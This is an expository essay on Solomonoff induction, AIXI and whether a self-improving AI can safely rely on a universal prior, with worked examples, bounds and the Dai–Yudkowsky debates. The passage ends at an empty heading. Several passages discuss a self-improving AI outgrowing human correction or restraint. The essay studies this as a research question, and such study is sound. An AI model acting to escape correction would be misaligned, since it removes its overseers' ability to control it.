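# Solomonoff induction and self-improving AI: whether a self-improving agent can rely on a universal prior

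## The question and the ideas it rests on

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. In ordinary software, a poor prior does limited harm because engineers notice the bad predictions and change the settings. But an AI that rewrites its own code uses its beliefs to choose the rewrites, so a mistake in its prior can carry over into every later version. By the time engineers notice the mistake, the system may be too capable, or changing too fast, for anyone to correct it. Its designers would therefore like a prior that they can set once, without knowing what environment the system will face.

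Solomonoff induction is the best-known candidate. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, published it in 1964. The method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines the predictions of the programs that fit the data so far. These initial weights are the prior, and its advocates call it universal because it doesn't refer to any particular subject or environment. It is a separate question whether an AI that improves itself could use such a prior, perhaps all the way to superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task).

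### Bayes' rule and the choice of a prior

Under Bayes' rule, a learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis H by the probability that H gave to the evidence E, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Suppose an urn holds either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white balls, and a learner gives each possibility a prior of 1/2. It draws a black ball and puts it back. Multiplying each prior by the probability of drawing black gives 1/2 × 1 for the all-black urn and 1/2 × 1/2 for the mixed one, so the probability of the all-black urn rises to 2/3. After ten black draws, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the all-black urn. A learner that gave the all-black urn a prior of zero would stay at zero after any number of draws.

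The rule does not supply the starting 1/2. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes an "establishment view" among Bayesian philosophers that rationality requires coherent probabilities and correct updating but leaves the prior open. The prior carries the learner's assumptions, which suit some circumstances and not others. Similarly, the "no free lunch" lesson in machine learning is that an algorithm that learns well in some settings must fail in others. A universal prior would be an exception to both, but Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's proposal is one.

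There is more than one way to spread belief evenly, and one of them prevents learning. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider a thousand draws from an urn with an unknown mix. One could treat every possible count of black balls as equally likely, or every possible sequence of draws. Roughly 10^300 sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none, so a learner that treats all sequences as equally likely is almost certain that the count will fall near the middle. Even after 900 black balls in a row, it still puts the chance of another at 1/2, because every continuation remains as likely as every other.

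A learner that starts by treating every possible count as equally likely does learn, but too slowly to accept a general law. In another of Rathmanner and Hutter's examples, there are a million ravens, and a learner has seen a thousand, all black. Its probability that all million are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent. More computing power would not help, since the arithmetic is already exact. Solomonoff proposed favouring simple hypotheses instead of spreading belief evenly.

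### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

The measure of simplicity comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is an idealised computer in which a head moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it, much as a laptop runs whatever software is installed. The description is a program, and in binary it is a string of 0s and 1s with a definite length.

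Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each, one random and one made up entirely of 9s. A one-line loop prints the 9s. For the random number there is in all likelihood no shortcut, and the program has to contain more or less the whole number. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), turns this contrast into a quantity. It is the length in bits of the shortest program p that outputs x on a chosen universal machine U:

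K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The chosen machine U is called the reference machine. A string that needs a long program on one machine may need a short one on another, so K(x) has no definite value until somebody picks U. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the idea of K(x) independently between 1964 and 1966. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff came to it from induction, Kolmogorov from information and Chaitin from randomness.

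Restricting hypotheses to programs that print strings is less limiting than it seems, because observations of the world can be encoded as a string. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, imagines a robot with a webcam that delivers 1920 × 1080 pixels in 32-bit colour sixty times a second. The webcam's output is a binary string that grows by about four billion bits a second. Asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow then means asking how the string continues.

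### The universal prior

In the universal prior, a program of n bits has weight 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit.

Under this scheme, the total weight of all strings is infinite, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and so the strings of each length have a total weight of one. The fix is to allow only sets of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. Bédard gives the example 0, 10, 110, 111, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and add up to one. By Kraft's inequality, the total for any such set is at most one. The proof assigns to each program the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. For an n-bit program, these numbers fill an interval of length 2^−n. Since no program begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their total length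 is at most one.

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, M, gives a string x the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over every program p for which U(p) begins with x

Each program includes only the bits that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. The probability that the next bit is 1, given x, is M(x1)/M(x). Solomonoff induction consists of conditioning the universal prior on the data so far in this way.

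Suppose only three programs reproduce the data so far. They are 5, 8 and 12 bits long. The shortest prints 1 next, and the other two print 0.

| Program length | Weight | Share of the total | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/32 = 128/4096 | 128/145 = 88.3% | 1 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 = 16/4096 | 16/145 = 11.0% | 0 |
| 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1/145 = 0.7% | 0 |

The predicted probability of a 1 is 88.3 per cent, and that of a 0 is 11.7 per cent. If the next bit is a 0, the 5-bit program is eliminated because it predicted a 1. The 8-bit program then has 16/17 of the remaining weight, about 94 per cent, and the 12-bit program has the other 6 per cent. The programs' relative weights depend only on the difference in their lengths, so a difference of four bits gives a ratio of 16 to 1 whether the programs are 8 and 12 bits long or 1,008 and 1,012.

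Rathmanner and Hutter present Solomonoff induction as a combination of two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. The method therefore gives short programs most of the initial weight and keeps some weight on every program that fits.

The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, and no computer can evaluate it exactly. It also covers worlds that involve chance. M represents a run of coin tosses as a large family of programs, each made up of a short routine followed by a record of how the coins fell. An alternative form shows the role of chance more clearly by averaging over hypotheses that are themselves probability distributions, giving each distribution ν the weight 2^−K(ν). *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two forms agree up to a constant factor for sequence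 prediction.

The mixture includes every computable way of predicting. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that one of these is an exact copy of the reader, which starts with a very low weight because a person takes a long program to describe. The main reason for taking the prior seriously is that the total error of Solomonoff induction relative to any computable predictor, including that copy, has a finite bound.

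### AIXI and recursive self-improvement

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the standard way of turning Solomonoff induction from a predictor into an agent that chooses actions. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI keeps the programs that match the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and weights them by length as before. It uses this mixture to calculate the expected total reward of every possible course of action, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats the process when the next observation arrives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as Solomonoff induction combined with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), with optimal planning over an infinite horizon. AIXI is a theoretical ideal that no one could run. It is also not a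 self-improving agent, because its formula never changes and does not treat the agent's own code as something that an action could alter.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves the system that makes its further improvements. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes it from mere self-modification, as when a computer virus reshuffles its code to escape detection, and from self-tuning, where the gains soon run out. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might be applied to its own source code and gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. A recursively self-improving system would also improve its ability to make improvements, and might replace its original algorithm several times. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good concluded that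 a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

No working example existed when Yampolskiy wrote, but there is now at least a partial one. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a May 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would earlier have done in two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with the work. People still take part in the work, so in Yampolskiy's terms this is indirect self-improvement. In direct self-improvement, the system makes all the changes itself.

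### How the question entered AI safety

Yudkowsky's early writing treated the starting state of a self-improving AI as a safety problem. He coined the term "seed AI" for a program that begins with little intelligence and rewrites its own source code without human help until it matches or exceeds human intelligence. According to the LessWrong entry *Seed AI*, success would depend on adequate starting conditions. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) holds that designers may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such measures can work well for a while and then fail completely. Designers should also assume that nobody will be able to restrain the AI by force. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with the AI's goals, but the same standard applies equally to a prior that produces good behaviour only while the agent is weak.

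In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky also argued that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or take off abruptly, and that steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic matches neither outcome so far, but the estimate is a weak test because the argument concerns a process that no longer needs people. If such a process does take off abruptly, its designers would have little time to discover that they had chosen the wrong prior.

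Around 2011 to 2012, Luke Muehlhauser made the question about priors explicit in a list of unsolved problems for researchers. He worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Open problems related to the singularity draft 1*, he asked, "How would an ideal agent with infinite computing power choose an ideal prior?" His guess was "an anthropic, non-Cartesian, higher-order-logic version of Solomonoff induction", and he also asked how to approximate it on a real computer. The longer version of the list, *So You Want to Save the World*, explains that the question matters because an AI with good goals can still do harm if its picture of the world is wrong.

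Each adjective in the guess describes a feature that M lacks. An anthropic version would account for the agent collecting evidence only from situations in which it exists to observe. This limit on its evidence can badly mislead the agent when it has too little evidence to move far from its prior. A non-Cartesian version would treat the agent as part of the world it models, whereas AIXI, like the mind in Descartes's philosophy, observes its environment from outside. A higher-order-logic version would state hypotheses in a logic that can describe properties and sets as well as individual things, so that the agent could take seriously a world containing time machines, or hypercomputers that solve problems no Turing machine can.

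One reader of the draft asked what was wrong with plain Solomonoff induction, and another found the worry about uncomputable worlds uninteresting. A third raised Pascal's Mugging, the problem that short programs can describe enormous stakes, so tiny probabilities of vast outcomes might determine everything the agent does. A penalty on programs that need a lot of time or memory would stop this, but the same reader called that a hack and asked whether explanations that need more computation are less likely to be true. The penalty is an example of a hand-set parameter, a number or rule that designers choose because it gives acceptable behaviour, with no principle that determines it.

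A designer who starts from the universal prior M must first determine whether its guarantees hold in the worlds the agent may meet. The designer must then choose a reference machine, since M has no definite values without one, and find a way to compute M, or something close enough to it, with finite time and memory. Because the agent will change its own code, it needs hypotheses that include itself, a way to handle logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the results of computations it has not had time to run), and a test for whether a proposed rewrite is an improvement. The designer must also decide which parameters can safely remain set by hand in a system that may become superintelligent, and what to do about hypotheses in the prior that could manipulate the agent. Existing self-improving systems offer some evidence on how many of these decisions a builder can avoid by not using a universal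 prior.

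## What the universal prior guarantees, and for which worlds

The case for the universal prior M rests on a single inequality, which implies two bounds. The log-loss bound limits how much worse M can score than any other predictor in its class, and it holds for every sequence of data. If a computable process produces the data, the squared-error bound also limits how much M's predictions can differ from the true probabilities. Much of the argument over whether M suits an agent in an unfamiliar world comes from confusing these two bounds.

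### Dominance and log loss

In its averaged form, M adds up the predictions of every hypothesis ν in its class, each with weight 2^−K(ν). No term in this sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

This property is called dominance. If ν takes 10 bits to describe, M gives every string, of any length, at least 1/1,024 of the probability that ν gives it. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derive the same inequality from programs in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Let q be the description that a universal machine reads to imitate another machine T. For every program that prints x on T, q followed by that program prints x on the universal machine. M counts all of these longer programs, and their total weight is 2^−length(q) times the total weight of the originals on T.

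The class contains every computable probability distribution, and also some hypotheses under which the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than one. This can happen because a program may print part of a string and then run forever without printing anything more. M's probabilities can also fall short in this way. Sterkenburg explains that the theory admits such hypotheses because the enlarged class has members, including M, that dominate every hypothesis in it, while no computable distribution dominates all the computable ones.

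Log loss turns dominance into a statement about prediction. After each bit, a predictor loses −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

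loss of M ≤ loss of ν + K(ν)

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, M loses at most about 1,000 bits more in total, over all time, than a predictor that knew the process from the start. Over a million observations, that averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per observation. The proof doesn't depend on where x came from.

In a deterministic world, the same reasoning limits the number of wrong guesses. The true process gives the actual data probability 1, so M(x) never falls below 2^−1,000. A predictor that always guesses the bit M makes more likely is wrong only when M gave the actual bit probability 1/2 or less. Each wrong guess therefore at least halves M(x), so there can be at most 1,000 of them. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors in deterministic environments at the order of K(μ), where μ is the true process.

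### Solomonoff's bound on squared error

Solomonoff's own theorem, from 1978, compares M with the truth. At each step, take M's probability that the next bit is 1, subtract the true probability, and square the difference. For binary sequences, the expected sum of these squares over all time satisfies

expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The bound on squared error follows from the one on log loss. The expected extra log loss over all time is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the expected squared error at that step, so the expected total squared error is at most K(μ) × ln 2 / 2. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, this is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so M is expected to make at most about 1,390 errors that large. Errors of 0.1 add only 0.01 each, so there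 could be nearly 35,000 of them.

Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) sets out the theorem's conditions. The true process must be a computable probability distribution. The total that the theorem bounds is an average over the sequences this process could produce, so predictions can do worse on an unlucky sequence. The theorem applies to a normalised version of M, rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one. Péter Gács later proved a version for M without rescaling, but with a much larger constant. K(μ) also depends on the reference machine, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a bad enough choice of machine makes the bounds arbitrarily large.

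The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff imagines asking a system about algebra until its errors are small and then switching to linguistics. The errors jump. This doesn't violate the theorem, because a process that covers both subjects takes more bits to describe than one that covers algebra alone, so the bound allows more total error. A self-improving agent could face the same jump each time its new abilities lead it into unfamiliar situations. Because it does not know K(μ), it can't infer from a long run of good predictions how much of the total error is still to come.

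Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable if it converges on the truth in every computable world, and optimal if it does nearly as well as every computable predictor in any world at all. Optimality assumes only that the competing predictors are computable, while reliability assumes that the world is computable, which may be false even if people can design only computable predictors.

### A device that no program can imitate

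Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that always answers this question correctly. The computer engineer Wei Dai used the idea of a halting oracle to argue that M leaves out something people can learn.

*is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005) tells a story in which aliens offer to sell humanity black boxes that they say are halting oracles. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses a universal prior that gives halting oracles a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so it concludes that the sample has been right by chance. Dai argues that people would eventually believe the aliens.

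A prior built on a more powerful kind of computer has the same problem, because it would give zero probability to computers more powerful still. Dai had earlier proposed a prior that doesn't rely on computers and instead weights each object by the length of its description in formal set theory. That prior also fails, because it gives no weight to a device that can tell whether any given statement of set theory is true. Dai's later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, traces such failures to a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which implies that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own statements. The device therefore has no finite description in the language of set theory.

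The AI in the story is a worse predictor than M would be, however. Suppose the scientists ask about programs in numerical order and receive a million answers. A short routine can reconstruct the whole list from two numbers, how many programs they asked about and how many of those halt. It runs all the programs side by side until the right number have halted, then marks the rest as running forever. The two numbers take about 50 bits, so M's total log loss on the million answers is at most about 50 bits plus the length of the routine. A predictor that treated each answer as a coin flip would lose a million bits. M's loss keeps growing very slowly as the list gets longer, so M gives zero probability to the box being right forever, though it gives a high probability to the box being right next time.

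### The Berry paradox and the search for a wider prior

Dai (2009) argued that no prior covers everything people can describe, so if M is too narrow, no other prior can fully fix the problem. The argument appeared in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, posted to the One Logic mailing list in May 2009. Berry's paradox concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words", a phrase that seems to define the integer in ten. Dai's version begins with any probability distribution P and considers the smallest integer x to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. (The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s.) The description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x far more probability than P does. Hence P is not universal, whichever distribution it is.

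Abram Demski, another member of the list, asked whether the argument needed the assumption that only length of description matters. Dai replied with a version that uses dominance alone. For each n, a new distribution P′ gives probability 1/3^n to the smallest object to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^n. Everywhere else, P′ is a scaled-down copy of P. As n grows, the ratio of P to P′ on these objects shrinks towards zero. P therefore doesn't stay above any fixed fraction of P′, so it does not dominate P′. Defining P′ takes a language at most one level richer than the one that defines P.

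This rules out a prior that dominates every distribution anyone could define. M still dominates the distributions in its own class, because the description of x provides no way to compute x. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raised this as an objection, and Dai replied that some uncomputable physics might allow a device to find x and display it. Another commenter argued that a device able to answer every question about the universe would have to answer questions about its own output, which leads to contradiction, so it should have probability zero. But Dai's device only has to decide the statements of one particular logic, and a universe that contains it can be richer than that logic. Dai's argument is stronger, but it only shows that such a device is conceivable. There is no evidence that the physics it requires exists.

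### Whether the agent could discover that its prior is wrong

In a 2010 post, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai claims that an agent that maximises expected utility under a universal prior could not come to suspect that the prior is wrong or incomplete. Humans came to suspect this after starting with no concept of probability and developing expected value, Bayesian updating and the universal prior.

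This is correct as a claim about the agent's probabilities. Bayes' rule only shifts weight among the hypotheses already in the prior, and the prior has no "none of the above" hypothesis. The agent could still predict the arguments of philosophers who reject universal priors, since one of its hypotheses is a program that imitates such a philosopher, but predicting their arguments would not lead it to adopt their conclusion.

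The agent would also see no reason to replace the prior. Under log loss, anyone who calculates expected losses with their own probabilities will find that those probabilities have the lowest expected loss. An agent that uses M to compare M with a proposed replacement will therefore expect to predict at least as well by keeping M. This is worrying in an agent that can rewrite itself, because being able to edit its prior would not lead it to repair this gap. The harm depends on whether the gap affects anything besides the agent's opinion of hypotheses such as "this box is a halting oracle".

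### Yudkowsky's reply

In reply to the Berry argument that Dai posted, Yudkowsky wrote that M is meant to compete with every computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe, and does not assume that the universe is computable. A physicist may believe in uncomputable laws, but if the physicist's reasoning is a computation, it is one of the predictors in the mixture, and M will predict nearly as well as the physicist does.

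The technical literature contains both readings. In *The New AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber describes Solomonoff's theory as assuming that a computable distribution generates the data. Sunehag and Hutter present computability as a requirement on the agent, which must offer a program as its guess about the future, but in their formal setting a program also generates the sequence. Yudkowsky is right about log loss, because the log-loss bound holds without assuming a computable source for the data, though the squared-error bound does need that assumption.

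Dai agreed that a person whose mind is computable could not beat M in a prediction game, but asked what would happen if people extended their minds with uncomputable physics. Demski pointed out that some uncomputable distributions dominate M, so M isn't the only distribution that does well against computable rivals. One advantage of M over a broader distribution that Schmidhuber had proposed is that M is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach it with guesses that eventually settle. Demski doubted that this was decisive, since a program could partly approximate the broader distribution too.

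### The adversarial sequence

In June, Dai proposed a contest that M loses. A being with a hypercomputer finds which bit M gives the higher probability and makes the next bit the opposite, so M's prediction is always wrong. A program that always predicts 0 is right whenever M predicts 1, which happens infinitely often because M gives 1 the higher probability after a long enough run of 1s. The program's lead over M in correct predictions therefore grows without limit.

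Yudkowsky replied that log loss is the proper measure of a belief, and that M's probabilities would move towards 50 per cent against this adversary. This follows from dominance, because one hypothesis in the mixture is that the bits are tosses of a fair coin. If this hypothesis takes 10 bits to describe, M's total loss after n rounds is at most n + 10 bits. The adversary makes M lose at least one bit per round, so the losses above one bit per round can add up to at most 10 bits over all time. Each time M gives the actual bit a probability of 0.4 or less, it loses at least 0.32 of a bit more than one bit, so this can happen at most 31 times. M is wrong in every round, but in all the other rounds it gives the actual bit a probability between 0.4 and 0.5.

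*Does Solomonoff always win?*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, separates the dispute into games with different rules. The table also includes the bets Dai introduced later in the thread.

| Game | Can a computable player beat M by an unlimited margin? |
|---|---|
| State a probability for each bit and receive its log score | No. The lead is at most K(ν) bits |
| Stake part of one's money on each bit at even odds, without going into debt | No. The rival ends with at most 2^K(ν) times as much money |
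| Guess each bit and win or lose one dollar | Yes, on an uncomputable sequence |
| Choose between bets with unequal payoffs | Yes, on an uncomputable sequence |

The staking game is the log-score game in another form. After n rounds, a player who divides the whole stake between 0 and 1 in proportion to the probabilities they assign has 2^n times the probability they gave to the actual sequence, so a bound on the ratio of two players' probabilities also bounds the ratio of their fortunes. In the dollar game, by contrast, M loses a dollar every round against the adversary. The winnings of "always 0" and "always 1" cancel, so at any time at least one of them is not behind.

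Dai defended counting errors by citing *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, in which Hutter proves a limit on how many more mistakes M makes than a predictor that knows the true process. Solomonoff's earlier theorem had not ruled out that M could make infinitely many mistakes where the informed predictor makes only a few. Counting errors is therefore a respectable test, and M passes it in computable worlds. Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to the adversary's sequence because that sequence is not computable.

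Yudkowsky also objected that the contest needs an opponent that is strictly more intelligent than the predictor and trying to defeat it. According to *Does Solomonoff always win?*, calling worlds with such an opponent rare requires a prior over all worlds, including uncomputable ones, and the Berry argument suggests that nobody can write one down. Several commenters pointed out that the same trick defeats every deterministic predictor, so it is no reason to prefer another of them to M. If the predictor is an ordinary program, the adversary can be one too, which is the core of an older argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam against universal learning methods.

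In the comments, Paul Christiano suggested giving each computable strategy a weight, reducing the weights of strategies that do badly, and picking one at random in proportion to weight each round. An adversary that knows the weights but not the random choice can no longer guarantee a win. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* reports that this method can keep the expected shortfall against any computable strategy to an arbitrarily small amount per round, plus a constant that grows as that amount shrinks. But the method appears to be harder to compute than the strategies it competes with. The post describes an unsuccessful search for a method that is optimal within its own class, as M is for log score. Yudkowsky was right about log score and Dai was right about forced guesses, although every deterministic rival shares M's weakness.

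### Bets that depend on uncomputable numbers

Dai then looked for a case without an adversary. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. Suppose a person believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The person can tell that the bet is excellent without calculating either number. In general, a reasoner may be able to prove that one action has a higher expected payoff than another even though both payoffs are uncomputable. M, however, mixes only predictors whose probabilities a program can calculate or approach from below.

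When Yudkowsky asked for a concrete decision problem, Dai proposed betting on a sequence of BB(1) ones, then a 0, then BB(2) ones, then a 0, then BB(4) ones, and so on. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 1 always pays 1/2^100. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. The zeros are so rare and so hard to predict that, after the first few, a person does best by always betting on 1. An agent that uses M keeps assigning some probability to the next 0 coming at a place with a short description, such as twice the last number or its square. Whenever that probability is above 1/2^100, the agent bets on 0 and gets nothing. It also misses the actual next 0, because the position is too complex for M to give it that much probability.

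Each mistake loses almost nothing, and the mistakes become rarer as the runs of ones get longer, but they never stop. Dai also described a variant with slowly growing numbers, to answer the complaint that the losses are too infrequent to matter. The example tests the claim that M does about as well as any computable rival in any world. "Always bet on 1" is a one-line program, so it counts as a computable rival even if the person using it has inside information about the sequence. The claim is a theorem for log score, but Dai's example refutes it for choices between unequal bets in uncomputable worlds, and the thread contains no rebuttal.

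### An agent that meets or builds a new kind of computer

The new computers engineers are developing do not raise this problem. A quantum computer is much faster than an ordinary one at some tasks, but an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time. So the log-loss bound still covers an agent that moves to quantum hardware and every successor that remains a program, and only a hypercomputer would take the agent outside the class.

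If the agent's surroundings contain a hypercomputer, such as a box that outputs whether a given program halts, the agent can learn to use it. A predictor that reads the box's answer and expects the program to behave accordingly is computable, because it only has to copy an answer that has already arrived as data. The mixture M therefore includes this predictor, and if the box is dependable, M soon predicts about as well as the predictor does. The agent would benefit from the box's answers while giving zero probability to the statement that the box is a halting oracle. A human scientist could not confirm the statement much better, because no finite test can show that a program runs forever.

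The guarantee is weaker when a rival has the hypercomputer and the agent doesn't. In a comment on *Does Solomonoff always win?*, Dai discusses Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes the answers to all halting questions and whose binary digits look random to any program. A person with a halting oracle can calculate the digits exactly. M's predictions settle at about 50 per cent, so it loses about one bit per digit relative to the person, with no upper limit on the total. Dai notes that the comparison may be unfair, because only the person has access to the oracle. An agent that could also query the oracle might do as well.

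Building a hypercomputer is a harder case, since the agent must decide whether to spend resources on the device before seeing its answers. The log-loss bound offers little help because it concerns predictions of data that arrive, and an agent that undervalues the project may never collect the data that would correct it. Dai suggested that an agent and a hypercomputer it had built might together count as a new agent with an uncomputable prior, but left open whether a Bayesian agent would make that change. The same difficulty arises for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. As Dai observed, its fixed axioms about the environment serve as its prior, and nobody has found axioms that express the idea that the world probably has a short mathematical description, computable or not.

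## Choosing the reference machine

The universal prior has one free parameter, the reference machine, which determines the weight of every hypothesis. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights for the hypotheses in the mixture. A designer could put 99.9 per cent of the prior on one favourite hypothesis, spread the other 0.1 per cent in the usual way, and still have a universal prior.

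### The invariance theorem and its constant

The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem, which the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* traces to a report that Solomonoff published in November 1960. Let U and V be universal machines, and let c be the length in bits of the shortest interpreter that lets U run V's programs. As in the proof of dominance, putting the interpreter in front of a program for V gives a program for U, so

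K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Likewise, M_U(x) is at least 2^−c times M_V(x), so a predictor that uses U loses at most c bits more in total than one that uses V, on a sequence of any length.

The theorem puts no limit on c. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million coin tosses, which an ordinary machine fed random bits would print with probability about 2^−1,000,000. He then defines a second machine that prints the string when given the program 0, and runs the rest of any program that begins with 1 as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is universal because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 added to the front. Yet when fed random bits, it prints the string with probability more than 1/2.

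Müller's odd machine predicts almost as well as the ordinary one. If the data differ from its built-in string, they soon rule out the program 0, and the total extra loss is at most one bit. The ordinary machine needs an interpreter of about a million bits to imitate the odd one, so it could lose about a million bits more than the odd machine, but only if the world produces that string.

Suppose instead that two machines need 200-bit interpreters for each other. That is only 25 bytes, but a hypothesis can have a weight of 2^−50 on one machine and 2^−250 on the other, a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. If each observation is twice as likely under the hypothesis as under its rivals, an agent with the unfavourable machine needs about 200 observations to reach the point where the other agent started. If a camera can settle the question, it may supply them in a fraction of a second. But if the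 question is whether a certain kind of rewrite damages the agent's judgement, each rewrite may supply one such observation at best, and the agent could do something irreversible long before it has collected 200.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for a short sequence, some machine will predict any given continuation, but they reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as the sequence grows. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this convergence as the standard response to machine dependence. Sterkenburg points out, however, that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Such sequences have probability zero if a computable process generates the data, so the reply works for prediction in a computable world, provided that the agent can wait for the predictions to converge.

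### Why acting is worse than predicting

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it gets the data to correct its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that AIXI learns the true value of its own course of action but in general doesn't learn the value of actions it never tries. A false belief that some action is disastrous can therefore last forever, because it keeps the agent from trying that action. They conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem and prove this by constructing priors under which it behaves absurdly.

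Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy π, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted average reward. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Leike and Hutter define a new environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent does what π prescribes. At the first departure from π, the reward drops to zero and stays there permanently, which they call hell. The new prior is

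ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because it includes ξ with positive weight and so gives every environment some weight.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes. Its observations therefore can't change their relative weights, and ν keeps its initial share of 1/(1+ε), which is about 99 per cent if ε is 0.01. Suppose π is "do nothing", which is worth 0.05 according to ξ, while the best alternative is worth 0.9. Under the new prior, doing nothing is still worth 0.05, because ν and ξ agree about it. The alternative is worth nothing in ν and 0.9 in ξ, so its weighted average is about 0.009. The agent does nothing, and will continue to do nothing unless the expected reward for it falls to around 0.01 or below.

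A small invariance constant does not rule this out. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic prior gives every sequence of observations at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, so if it were used only for prediction, its total loss would never exceed that of ξ by as much as eight bits. Two hundred one-bit observations could undo the disagreement in the earlier example, but here a disagreement of less than eight bits persists however much data the agent receives.

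Leike and Hutter apply the result to simple tasks. In one, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. Such a prior can also make an agent choosing among slot machines stay forever with any machine that pays something. It can't trap an agent that cares only about its next reward, because that agent ignores threats about the distant future. It also can't trap an agent that looks far enough ahead in an environment where it can always get from any situation to any other. A self-improving agent that can overwrite its own goals or memory is not in such an environment.

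A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Its reference machine scrambles the agent's first m actions with an m-bit string at the start of each program. Every such string carries equal weight, so after averaging, the actions have no effect on the expected observations. AIXI then rates all policies equally, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine has no program of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if someone extends the agent's lifetime without changing the machine.

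### What remains of AIXI's optimality

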